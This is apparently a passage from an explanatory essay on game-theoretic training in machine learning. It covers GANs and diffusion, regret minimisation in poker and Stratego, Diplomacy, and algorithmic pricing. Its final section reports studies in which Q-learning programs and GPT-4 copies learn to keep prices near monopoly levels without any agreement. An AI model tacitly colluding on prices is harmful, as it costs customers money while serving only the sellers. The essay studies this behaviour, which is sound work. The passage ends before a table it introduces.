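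Simultaneous gradient steps fail on the brightness game, even though it is among the easiest games to solve. So when a GAN's training spirals or collapses, the cause may be a hard game, an unsuitable method on an easy game, or something else, such as a discriminator that has memorised its training photographs. We can't tell which from the failure alone.

Gradient descent with small steps reaches a stationary point of any smooth function in a reasonable time, though that point may be a poor one. The theorems rule out a gradient method with the same guarantee for all smooth two-player games. Engineers therefore have to rely on special structure, such as monotonicity, or on experiment. This supports Wadia and colleagues' search for tractable kinds of game, and it undermines the hope that a better optimiser would make solving games as routine as minimisation.

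### Image generation went back to a single loss

Most researchers who wanted better images eventually stopped playing the game. In 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel showed that *diffusion models*, an idea from 2015, could produce high-quality images. Engineers take a photograph $x_0$ and mix it with random noise $\varepsilon$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $a_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level $t$ rises. They then train a network $\varepsilon_\theta$ to work out which noise they added, by minimising

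$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2.$$

The network makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little of it at each step. The 2020 version takes 1,000 steps.

A network trained to remove noise uses the standard recipe of a fixed source of data, one loss and gradient descent. Because the engineers added the noise themselves, the correct answer is known and does not change as the network improves. In a GAN, by contrast, the generator's target changes whenever the discriminator learns.

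In 2021 Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol of OpenAI compared the two approaches in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their diffusion model scored 4.59 on a measure of the difference between generated and real images, while the best version of BigGAN scored 6.95 (lower is better). DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion, which brought image generation to a wide public in 2022, both used diffusion. Some later systems generate an image piece by piece, as a language model generates words, and they are also trained by minimising a single loss.

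Image generation, a prominent part of machine learning, moved from equilibria to optimisation when it switched from GANs to diffusion models, and its results improved. This is the strongest evidence in any of these cases against the claim that machine learning is moving from optimisation to equilibria. The drawback is that a diffusion model needs many passes through the network to make an image, while a GAN needs only one.

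It is less clear how much of the improvement came from getting rid of the game, because diffusion models also benefited from new network designs and far more computing power. In *The GAN Is Dead; Long Live the GAN!* (2024), Yiwen Huang and colleagues combined a better-behaved objective with a modern network design and dropped most of the usual tricks. Their GAN trained stably and compared well with diffusion models on several standard datasets, but by then most developers had found an approach that worked without such care.

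Even while GANs dominated, their users adjusted the game more than they solved it. They changed the generator's loss, penalised the discriminator and stopped training before the collapse. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes such remedies as practical methods that do not solve the game exactly. Researchers then went further and replaced the game with a minimisation problem.

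Engineers building image generators could abandon the game because the discriminator represented nobody, so removing it didn't change the task. A lender can't remove its borrowers, and a drug regulator can't remove the drug companies. The history of GANs is therefore good evidence that engineers avoid games when they can, but we can't infer much from it about what they can do when a game involves other people.

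Developers now use min-max training mostly as a component of larger systems. Stable Diffusion works on compressed images, and its developers trained the compressor partly against a discriminator to keep the details sharp. Others use discriminators to train diffusion models to produce an image in one to four steps instead of dozens, which recovers much of the speed of a GAN. Some methods for training language models on human preferences also take the form of two-player games.

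It survives, too, where the opponent is real. An attacker can sometimes make an image classifier fail by changing each pixel too slightly for a person to notice. *Adversarial training* prepares for this by minimising the loss under the worst change $\delta$ of a limited size:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le r} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\right].$$

For a simple classifier that adds up weighted pixels, the worst attack has an exact formula. If an attacker can change every pixel by up to $r$, the score moves by at most $r$ times the sum of the absolute weights. With 1,000 pixels, weights of 0.01 or −0.01 and $r = 0.1$, the maximum change is 1. The engineer can subtract this maximum change from the classifier's margin and minimise the training loss as usual, without treating the attacker as a second player.

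Deep networks have no such formula, so engineers approximate the worst attack on each image with a few gradient steps. Training then takes several times as much computation, and the network usually becomes somewhat less accurate on ordinary images. It is also protected only against attacks that those few steps can find, and a real attacker may take more steps.

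## Poker and Stratego: finding strong strategies by self-play

A poker player, like an image classifier under attack, faces an opponent who looks for weaknesses. But a computer can simulate poker exactly and with little computation, so a program can prepare by *self-play*, playing against copies or earlier versions of itself and adjusting its strategy. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) follows the idea from TD-Gammon, an early backgammon program, to AlphaGo, which reached world-champion level at Go in 2016. Unlike Go players, who can see the whole board, poker players can't see each other's cards, and this changes what a strong strategy looks like.

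### Why a good player has to be unpredictable

In an invented game, Carla and Dan have put $100 in a pot. Carla draws a card that is equally likely to beat Dan's card or lose to it, and only she sees it. She can check, in which case the player with the better card wins the pot, or bet another $100. If she bets, Dan can fold, which gives her the pot, or call by adding $100. Carla should always bet with a winning card, but it is harder to decide what she should do with a losing one.

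If Carla never bluffs, Dan learns to fold whenever she bets. She wins the pot with good cards and nothing with bad cards, an average of $50 a hand. If she always bluffs, Dan learns to call, so she wins $200 with good cards and loses $100 with bad cards, again an average of $50. Her best strategy is to bluff with a random half of her bad cards, so that one bet in three is a bluff. If Dan calls, he loses $100 two times in three and wins $200 one time in three, so on average he does equally well by calling or folding. Carla averages $75 a hand whatever he does.

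Carla has to choose at random when to bluff, because if she bluffed with every second losing card, Dan could work out the pattern. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) compares this to a penalty kick, where a kicker who always shoots to the same side is easy to stop. "The more you bluff, the more your opponent expects it," says Samuel Sokota, who designs game-playing programs, in Zewe's *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego* (2026).

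The *exploitability* of a strategy is how much more an opponent who knew it could win than against an equilibrium strategy. If Carla never bluffs, her exploitability is $25, the difference between $75 and $50. For a pair of strategies $x$ and $y$ in a zero-sum game, where $u$ is the first player's payoff, Kubíček and colleagues add the two players' possible gains:

$$\mathcal{E}(x, y) = \max_{x'} u(x', y) - \min_{y'} u(x, y').$$

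This is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else.

*PokaiTrainer* (2026) measured the value of randomness in competitive Pokémon, where both players choose their moves at the same time. An opponent who knew the program's strategy gained about 300 times as much per decision when the program always chose its most likely move as when it drew moves at random from its full mixed strategy.

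A good record doesn't prove that a strategy is hard to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock breaks even against someone who plays each option a third of the time, but loses every round to someone who notices and plays paper. In *PokaiTrainer*'s tests, a program that did not aim for equilibrium won 51.7% of 2,048 games against one that did, although it was much easier to exploit.

### Regret matching in rock-paper-scissors

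A program can find such mixed strategies with *regret matching*, which the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell published in 2000. For each action, the player keeps a running total of how much more it would have earned by choosing that action in every past round. If $R_a$ is the total for action $a$, and $R_a^+$ is the same number with negative values replaced by zero, the player chooses $a$ in the next round with probability

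$$p_a = \frac{R_a^+}{\sum_b R_b^+}.$$

If no total is positive, it chooses each action with equal probability. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The first four rounds might go like this, with totals and probabilities in the order rock, paper, scissors.

| Round | Player | Opponent | Payoff | Total regrets | Next probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | rock | paper | −1 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
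| **2** | scissors | rock | −1 | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| **3** | paper | rock | 1 | 0, 3, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| **4** | paper | scissors | −1 | 2, 3, 1 | 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 |

In the first round the player lost with rock. Paper would have drawn, which is 1 point better, and scissors would have won, which is 2 points better. The player won the third round, so the other two actions would have done worse and their totals fell. After four rounds the player has scored −2, while always playing paper would have scored 1. The difference of 3 is the player's regret, and it equals the largest total.

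The rule works because its probabilities balance the regrets. If $r_a$ is the regret that action $a$ gains in the next round, the sum of $R_a^+ r_a$ over all actions is zero on average, because the player weights its own payoff by the same totals. When we square the totals and add them, the cross terms therefore cancel, leaving at most the old sum plus the squares of the $r_a$. With $n$ actions and payoffs that differ by at most $D$, the sum of squares after $T$ rounds is at most $nD^2T$ on average, so

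$$\frac{\text{Regret}_T}{T} \le \frac{D\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

In rock-paper-scissors the right side is $2\sqrt{3}/\sqrt{T}$, or about 0.035 after 10,000 rounds. Regret matching is therefore a no-regret method, whatever the opponent does.

### From one decision to a whole game

A poker strategy specifies what to do at every point where the player might have to act. A player with just 100 such points and two options at each has $2^{100}$ fixed strategies, far too many to keep a total for each. *Counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), published by Martin Zinkevich and colleagues in 2007, instead keeps a total for each option at each decision point, which makes 200 totals in this example.

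A decision point is an *information set*, which Huh and Mohapatra (2023), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe as all the information an agent has when it decides. In poker, that means the player's own cards and the betting so far. An information set $I$ covers several possible situations $h$, one for each hand the opponent might hold. CFR values action $a$ there by

$$v(I, a) = \sum_{h \in I} \pi_{-i}(h)\, u_i(h, a),$$

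where $u_i(h,a)$ is player $i$'s expected payoff from choosing $a$ in situation $h$ and following the current strategies afterwards. The weight $\pi_{-i}(h)$ is the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices lead to $h$, assuming that the player does everything it can to get there. This assumption is what makes the value counterfactual. Without it, the program would learn almost nothing about parts of the game that its current strategy avoids.

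Suppose Carla and Dan start by choosing each action half the time. When Dan faces a bet, Carla may have a winning card or a losing one. Each case has a weight of $1/2 \times 1/2 = 1/4$, the chance that she has that card times the chance that she bets with it. Calling is worth $\tfrac14 \times (-100) + \tfrac14 \times 200 = 25$ dollars and folding is worth nothing, so his half-and-half strategy is worth 12.50. His regret is 12.50 for calling and −12.50 for folding, so in the second round he calls every bet.

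The table shows how play continues if both use CFR. From the second round on, Carla always bets with a winning card.

| Round | Carla bluffs with a losing card | Dan calls a bet |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 50% | 50% |
| **2** | 50% | 100% |
| **3** | 0% | 100% |
| **4** | 0% | 25% |
| **5–6** | 0% | 0% |
| **7** | 67% | 0% |
| **8–10** | 100% | 0% |

Once Dan calls everything, Carla stops bluffing. He notices and folds, so she starts bluffing again. Both overshoot, much as the two networks in the brightness game did. But over the ten rounds, Carla bluffs with 47% of her losing cards on average, close to the equilibrium of 50%. Dan's average, 28%, is still well below his equilibrium, which is also 50%.

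Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret for the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at that player's decision points. Regret matching keeps each of these small relative to the number of rounds, so regret for the whole game is small too.

### Why the averages reach equilibrium

Suppose two players in a zero-sum game have played $T$ rounds. Let $v$ be the first player's average payoff, $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ the players' average strategies, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ their regrets per round. Playing a fixed strategy against each of the second player's past strategies in turn earns the same, on average, as playing it against $\bar y$. The definition of regret therefore gives

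$$\max_{x} u(x, \bar y) \le v + r_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{y} u(\bar x, y) \ge v - r_2.$$

Subtracting the second inequality from the first gives $\mathcal{E}(\bar x, \bar y) \le r_1 + r_2$. If both regrets shrink towards zero, the average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium. Players can reach an equilibrium this way without anyone computing it directly. PPAD-hardness does not apply because the result covers only two-player zero-sum games.

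The proof applies only to the averages. The latest strategies may keep swinging, as Carla's and Dan's did, so a program has to store the averages as well. This is easy with a table of probabilities, but averaging the parameters of two neural networks does not in general average their strategies. Kubíček and colleagues call averaging strategies resource-intensive and impractical for large networks. One alternative is to train a strategy against an opponent that always plays the best response to it. *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (2019) shows that gradient methods then converge to an approximate equilibrium, but this requires computing the best responses.

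With more players, or when the payoffs don't add up to zero, low regret guarantees less. Play approaches a *coarse correlated equilibrium*. Imagine a mediator who draws a combination of actions $a$ from a joint distribution $\sigma$ and tells each player its part. As MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2023) defines it, the distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player $i$ would do better on average by committing to some fixed action $a_i'$ while the others follow the mediator:

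$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}[u_i(a)] \ge \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}[u_i(a_i', a_{-i})].$$

The mediator can be the record of past play. A player's average regret is then the most it could have gained per round by always playing one fixed action. *Implicit Strategic Optimization* (Xia, Tian and colleagues, 2026) bounds the distance from a coarse correlated equilibrium by the sum of the players' average regrets.

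Under this weaker result, players may do badly if they follow their average strategies independently. Suppose two drivers meet at a crossing, where going first is worth 1, waiting is worth 0 and a crash is worth −10 to each driver. If a traffic light makes them take turns, each averages 0.5 and neither would gain by always going or always waiting, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Each driver's average strategy is to go half the time, but if they do so independently, they crash on a quarter of their meetings and each loses 2.25 on average. In a two-player zero-sum game, each player can safely use their average strategy independently, but here the good outcome depended on coordination.

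### From Libratus to Ataraxos

The table lists the main matches. Poker results are in big blinds per 100 hands. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) puts a strong professional's win rate at about 5.

| System and game | Opponents | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Libratus, two-player poker (2017)** | four professionals | 120,000 hands | +14.7 |
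| **Pluribus, six-player poker (2019)** | five professionals at a time | 10,000 hands | +4.8 |
| **DeepNash, Stratego (2022)** | ranked online players | 50 games | 42 wins |
| **GTO Wizard AI, two-player poker (2022)** | Slumbot, a champion program | 150,000 hands | +19.4 |
| **Ataraxos, Stratego (2025)** | Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player | 20 games | 15 wins, 4 draws, 1 loss |
| **Generals.io program (2026)** | the two strongest humans | 256 and 50 games | 189 and 32 wins |

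Libratus, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, comes closest to the theory above. No-limit Texas hold'em has more than $10^{164}$ positions, so they used a form of CFR to solve a simplified version with fewer bet sizes and with similar hands grouped together. During play, the program worked out a more detailed strategy for the rest of the current hand. Overnight, it filled in gaps in its strategy that the professionals had been probing. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) reports that Libratus took more than 15 million hours of processor time. Some of its strategies were new to its opponents. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) mentions its aggressive "overbets", bets larger than the pot, which were not then part of top-level play.

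Pluribus, also by Brown and Sandholm, trained with a version of CFR for eight days on a single server. With six players, the proof that average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium doesn't apply, and even an exact equilibrium strategy could lose if the other five players changed their strategies. Pluribus still won, by 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands with a standard error of 2.5. It probably helped that poker's rules forbid players to team up.

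GTO Wizard AI is a commercial program that combines equilibrium-finding algorithms with deep learning and self-play. Its makers, who also ran the match against Slumbot, tested general-purpose language models against it in a 2026 benchmark. Every model lost, the best by 16 big blinds per 100 hands. Li and colleagues later cut the loss to 5.7 by giving a newer model detailed advice written by expert players. GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it doesn't take advantage of a player who mixes reasonable actions in the wrong proportions. These losses come only from choosing actions that an equilibrium player would never choose, and Provost and colleagues think the models are probably much more exploitable than their scores suggest.

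Stratego hides far more than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and there are more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. The successful poker programs reasoned about every hand the opponent might hold, which is impossible here. DeepNash, from DeepMind, therefore trained a neural network by self-play and added a penalty to stop its strategy from circling. Kubíček and colleagues describe a common version of this *regularisation*. In each update, the player looks for the strategy $\pi$ that maximises

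$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a) - \eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi, \pi_M),$$

where $q(a)$ is the value of action $a$ and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi$ is from a reference strategy $\pi_M$. The solution chooses each action with a probability proportional to $\pi_M(a)\,e^{q(a)/\eta}$.

Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter each. Paper is then worth 0.25, rock 0 and scissors −0.25. The best response is to play only paper, but the opponent would then do better by switching to scissors. With a reference strategy of one third each and $\eta = 1$, the player shifts only to 42% paper, 33% rock and 25% scissors. With $\eta = 0.1$, it plays paper 92% of the time. A large enough $\eta$ stops the circling, as the penalty did in the brightness game. A penalty usually shifts the equilibrium, so the program corrects for this by gradually weakening the penalty, or by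 replacing the reference with the strategy it last settled on and starting again.

In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) describe Ataraxos, a program they built on this idea. It makes large updates under a strong penalty early in training, and smaller ones under a weaker penalty later. They found that weakening the penalty too quickly produced rapid early gains but left the program with too little randomness, so it was often easy to exploit. During a game, a second network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos plays out possible continuations from several of these predictions and makes one more update of the same kind.

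DeepNash's 42 wins put it among the top players on the website where it played, but Sokota and colleagues judge that it fell short of the best humans. They trained Ataraxos for a few thousand dollars, about one five-hundredth of DeepNash's computing cost. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses and knew that the program would not adapt to him, but he won only one of 20 games. This is a small sample against a single player, though Ataraxos also won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship. A program that Sokota and colleagues trained with the same techniques beat three of the four top-ranked players of Barrage, a shorter form of Stratego.

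The newest programs look much less like Libratus than like ordinary *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its policy towards those that earn more. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, tested how much the specialised methods add. In more than 7,000 training runs on games where they could compute exploitability exactly, deep-learning methods based on CFR and two other game-theoretic approaches did not outperform general-purpose gradient methods. The program for Generals.io, a strategy game in which players can't see the whole map, trained for a week on four graphics processors, using what Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, call plain policy-gradient self-play. It played best with a moving average of its parameters,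 although averaging parameters carries no guarantee. In poker, Kubíček and colleagues used regularised self-play on a single graphics processor to match an improved version of Slumbot.

Optimisation and equilibria overlap here. Game theory explains why Stratego needs a mixed strategy and why the penalty helps, but the program still learns by adjusting a network in gradient steps, as an image classifier does, with an extra term in its loss. The proofs of convergence cover simplified versions of these methods, and the evidence that the full versions work comes from matches. Training also relied on an exact simulator, in which Ataraxos finished 163 million games, and nobody has such a simulator for borrowers or drug companies.

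### Diplomacy: when there are many equilibria

In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria are equally good for a given player, and a player's strategy from one equilibrium is safe against an opponent's strategy from another. A program can therefore train entirely against itself and then play unfamiliar opponents. This approach fails when players can gain by cooperating. For example, everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right. A program that learned to drive by self-play might settle on the right, which would work among copies of itself but cause crashes in Britain, where people drive on the left.

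Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private, then reveal their moves simultaneously. Nobody can get far without allies. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Anton Bakhtin and colleagues at Meta trained a program by self-play, without human data, for a version that bans messages. It was superhuman in a two-player variant. In the seven-player game, one copy of it did poorly against six programs trained on human games, and one of those programs did poorly against six copies of it. Bakhtin and colleagues took this as evidence of several incompatible equilibria, and suggested that self-play alone may not be enough to master Diplomacy.

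Meta's Cicero, published in 2022, played the full game of Diplomacy, including the negotiations. It combined a language model, which wrote the messages, with a planner that predicted the other players' moves. The planner learned partly by self-play, with a penalty for straying from a reference strategy that imitated human players. The formula is almost the same as the one for Stratego. The Stratego program gradually removes the penalty's influence, but Cicero keeps the penalty because a strategy that is excellent against copies of Cicero may be useless against people who expect different alliances.

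Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. Its average score was 25.8%, more than twice the average of its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game. Some of this success came from its messages, but the planning also works without them. Bakhtin and colleagues later used a similar penalty to train a program for the version of the game without messages. It came first in a 200-game tournament with 62 human players.

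### Is equilibrium the right goal?

Well before these systems existed, Yoav Shoham, Rob Powers and Trond Grenager complained in *If Multi-agent Learning Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* (2007) that researchers kept proving that learning algorithms converge to equilibrium without explaining why this was worth achieving. They separated five purposes that the field had mixed together. One is to compute the solution of a game, and equilibrium is a sensible target for that. Another is to describe how people learn, and such a description has to match how people really behave. A third is to build an agent that earns as much as possible, which requires knowing which opponents it will meet.

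In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy only breaks even on average against an opponent who always plays rock, while always playing paper wins every round. Li (2026) writes that equilibrium strategies in poker are likewise safe in the worst case but need not earn the most against weak or predictable opponents. Powers and Shoham proposed that an agent should instead play nearly a best response to a chosen class of opponents, do well against copies of itself, and never earn much less than it could guarantee itself against any opponent.

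Peter Stone, a computer scientist who works on robot soccer, thought the critique did not go far enough. He replied that multi-agent learning includes problems that game theory cannot usefully describe, and that researchers did not yet know whether such learning can work in complex settings.

In two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium strategy is a good one to aim for because it guarantees its result against every opponent, including one who has studied it for weeks. The designer therefore doesn't have to predict who the opponent will be. A player who departs from equilibrium to exploit a weak opponent becomes exploitable too, since an opponent who seems to play only rock may be waiting to switch to scissors. Niemeijer's single win in 20 games suggests that playing this safely need not weaken results much, even against the best human player.

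Another defence is that regret is defined without reference to equilibrium. A program that keeps using regret matching against an opponent who always plays rock soon settles on paper and earns close to 1 point per round. It reaches equilibrium only if the opponent is also learning well. Regret matching therefore meets part of Shoham and colleagues' demand, although a fixed equilibrium strategy does not.

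But calculating regret means holding the other player's past choices fixed, which can be a serious mistake outside zero-sum games. Suppose the two hospitals from the first example decide every month whether to contribute their records. Hospital B contributes in the first month and then copies whatever A did the month before. If A always contributes, it earns 1 a month, or 100 over a hundred months. If A always withholds, it earns 2 in the first month and nothing afterwards. Yet its regret is zero, because A would have lost 1 each time it contributed while B withheld. To earn the 100, A has to consider how its choice this month will change what B does next.

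## Pricing algorithms: learned behaviour that nobody designed

When two shops reset their prices every day, the price one sets today can affect what the other charges tomorrow. Members of a cartel exploit this by illegally agreeing to keep prices high. If each shop instead leaves pricing to its own learning program, trained only to earn as much as possible, the programs may settle on high prices without any agreement and without either owner intending it.

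### Why repeated pricing has many equilibria

Suppose each shop can price high or low. If both price high, each earns 10 a day, and if both price low, each earns 5. A shop that undercuts a high-priced rival earns 15 and leaves the rival with 2. On any single day, pricing low is better whatever the other shop does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to price low.

The answer changes if the shops compete every day. Let $\delta$ be the value of the next day's profit relative to the same profit today, and suppose both shops price high until somebody undercuts, then price low for good. A shop that goes along with this earns 10 every day. One that undercuts earns 15 once and 5 every day afterwards. Going along is at least as good if

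$$\frac{10}{1-\delta} \ge 15 + \frac{5\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

Multiplying both sides by $1-\delta$ gives $10 \ge 15 - 10\delta$, so high prices hold when profit tomorrow is worth at least half as much as the same profit today. If $\delta$ is 0.95, keeping the high price is worth 200 and undercutting is worth 110. The threat is credible because once both shops charge low prices, neither can gain by raising its price alone.

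Two days of retaliation are enough to deter undercutting. Undercutting gains 5 at once, and each later day of low prices costs the undercutter 5. With $\delta = 0.95$, one day of retaliation costs 4.75 in today's terms, slightly less than the gain, while two days cost 9.26.

Pricing low every day is still an equilibrium, and so is pricing high on weekdays and low at weekends, backed by the same threat. Game theorists call the general result the *folk theorem*, because many of them knew it before anyone published it. If players are patient enough, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium as long as it gives each of them more than they could guarantee themselves, which here is 5 a day. The theory therefore shows that two pricing programs could keep prices high, but researchers have to run the programs to find out whether they will.

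### What simple programs learned

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a market in which two or more pricing programs compete. In the basic version, two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 per unit to supply. If the sellers competed for a single period, both would charge about 1.47, while a single owner of both would charge about 1.92. The programs choose from 15 prices that span slightly more than this range. Their input includes both prices from the previous period, but they aren't given a model of demand and can't communicate.

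Each program uses *Q-learning*, a basic form of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total profit, now and later, from charging price $a$ in situation $s$. The situation is the pair of prices from the period before, so there are 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After earning a profit $\pi$ and arriving in a new situation $s'$, the program updates one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big].$$

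The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much new information changes the estimate. Suppose the entry was 180, the program earned 10, and the best entry for the new situation is 190. With $\alpha = 0.15$ and $\delta = 0.95$, the new estimate is $0.85 \times 180 + 0.15 \times (10 + 0.95 \times 190)$, or about 181.6. At first the program picks prices at random, but it picks the price with the highest estimate more and more often.

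Christopher Watkins designed Q-learning in 1989 for a single learner in an environment whose rules stay the same. In the pricing study, the other seller was learning too, so no theorem guaranteed that the programs would settle into stable behaviour, though nearly all did. MIT's course on multiagent learning uses the study as an example of what can go wrong when each program trains without accounting for the others.

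To compare the results with competition and monopoly, Calvano and colleagues calculated the *profit gain*

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per seller, $\pi^N$ the profit under one-period competition and $\pi^M$ the profit under monopoly. The gain was between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning rates and amounts of experimentation. In the version they studied most closely it was 85%. For every 100 potential customers, that is a profit of about 32 per seller, compared with 22.3 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly. With three sellers the gain fell to 64%, and with four to 56%.

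To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for a single period and then let it return to its own strategy. The other program cut its price in the next period, and both then raised their prices gradually, usually reaching the old level within five to seven periods. When both had settled on 1.78, for example, the other program's next price was about 1.54, whatever the size of the first cut. Undercutting typically lowered a program's long-run profit by 3–4%, and it failed to raise profit in more than 95% of cases.

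After a small price cut, both programs cut their prices further in the next period. Retaliation would explain this better than prices drifting back to their earlier level. None of the programs retaliated forever, probably because they were experimenting while they learned. With permanent retaliation, a single random price cut would have trapped them both at low prices.

### Strategy or poor learning?

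A program can charge a high price without having learned to retaliate, because it may never have learned that undercutting pays. Suppose the two shops' programs have no memory and happen to change their prices together. In each program's data, high prices bring in 10 and low prices 5, so both settle on high prices. Neither ever prices low while the other prices high, so the 15 from undercutting never appears in their data. Karsten Hansen, Kanishka Misra and Mallesh Pai reported in 2021 that bandit algorithms which ignore their competitors can end up with high prices in a similar way.

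John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that prices were much more competitive when programs also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged, using what those prices would have earned. In *Artificial Collusion* (2022), Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel examined how the Q-learning program works and saw no immediate reason for alarm.

Another objection is that training takes too long. With typical settings, the programs took about 850,000 periods to settle, or eight years at one price change every five minutes. Prices start to rise well before that, and a seller could train its program in a simulation first. But when Calvano and colleagues paired each trained program with one it had not trained against, the profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original training time.

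High prices largely disappeared when retaliation could not work, which is the study's best evidence that they were not simply a result of poor learning. Programs without memory priced close to the competitive level. The profit gain also fell to 16% when the discount factor $\delta$ was 0.35, just below the point, about 0.4, where even permanent retaliation can no longer support monopoly prices. In about half the sessions, the programs ended up playing best responses to each other, and on average a program could have gained only 0.2% by changing its strategy. Poor learning still seems to play a part, because the profit gain rose slightly again as $\delta$ fell further, which strategic behaviour can't explain.

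*Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) adds evidence that pricing programs learn strategies for keeping prices high. When Q-learning programs could observe whether demand was strong or weak, and gave only moderate weight to future profits, they charged less in booms and kept prices relatively high in downturns. Undercutting brings a larger immediate gain in a boom, so high prices are harder to sustain. Programs that had just failed to discover undercutting would not obviously produce this pattern.

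Programs can also produce high prices without making threats or learning badly. Eshwar Ram Arunachaleswaran, Natalie Collina and colleagues proved this in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2025). In an invented example, one customer a day will pay up to $10 for a product that costs nothing to make, and buys from the cheaper of two sellers. Ordinary competition would push the price towards zero. But seller B tosses a coin every morning to choose between $4.90 and $10, whatever seller A does.

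Seller A uses a no-regret algorithm. It would earn $4.89 a day by charging $4.89 and making every sale, but about $5 a day by charging $9.99 and selling on half the days, so it learns to charge $9.99. Seller B earns $2.45 a day on average, and customers pay about $7.45. Neither seller threatens the other, yet both earn far more than they would under competition. The theorem covers any no-regret algorithm for A and any pricing rule for B that earns at least as much as choosing prices at random.

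### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in Germany in 2017. German stations have to disclose their prices, so the software can track competitors continuously and researchers can study the results. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that adopting the software raised margins, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it.

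Nobody publishes a list of which stations use the software, so the researchers inferred adoption from the prices. They looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how it reacted to oil prices and the weather. If at least two of these changed within four weeks, they counted the station as an adopter. They counted about 20% of stations as adopters, most of them in the summer of 2017.

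Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't, for instance because they expect demand to grow. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it to predict whether a given station would. This method assumes that the brand's decision affects a station's margin only through the software. The assumption would fail if a brand introduced a new pricing policy along with the software.

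Clark and Ershov (2023), in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, report that margins rose by about 15% on average. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where every station adopted algorithmic pricing than where none did. Pump prices rose by a much smaller percentage, because most of the price is tax and the cost of fuel. An earlier working paper by Assad et al. estimated increases in margins of 9% on average and 28% in markets with two stations, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

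The comparison between markets suggests that the software did more than help stations predict demand, because better predictions should also have benefited stations without competitors and lone adopters in competitive markets. Once every station in a market had adopted the software, the stations also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This resembles the retaliation in the simulations.

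However, the programs may not have learned it independently. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one developer, a2i Systems. Stations that share a supplier might charge similar prices because of how the supplier designed its product. Clark and Ershov recommend that regulators take a census of the software to find out. They say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the companies involved.

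### Language models as price setters

A language model can set prices without hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each copy received recent prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote plans for its next turn. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or retaliation, or that the competitor was a program.

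The researchers tried two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. The first repeated that the model should not do anything to undermine profit. The second encouraged it to experiment and mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. With the first, profits came close to the monopoly level, and prices sometimes exceeded the monopoly price. The table gives averages for the second set and for a February 2026 repeat of the first with GPT-5.2, alongside the two benchmarks.

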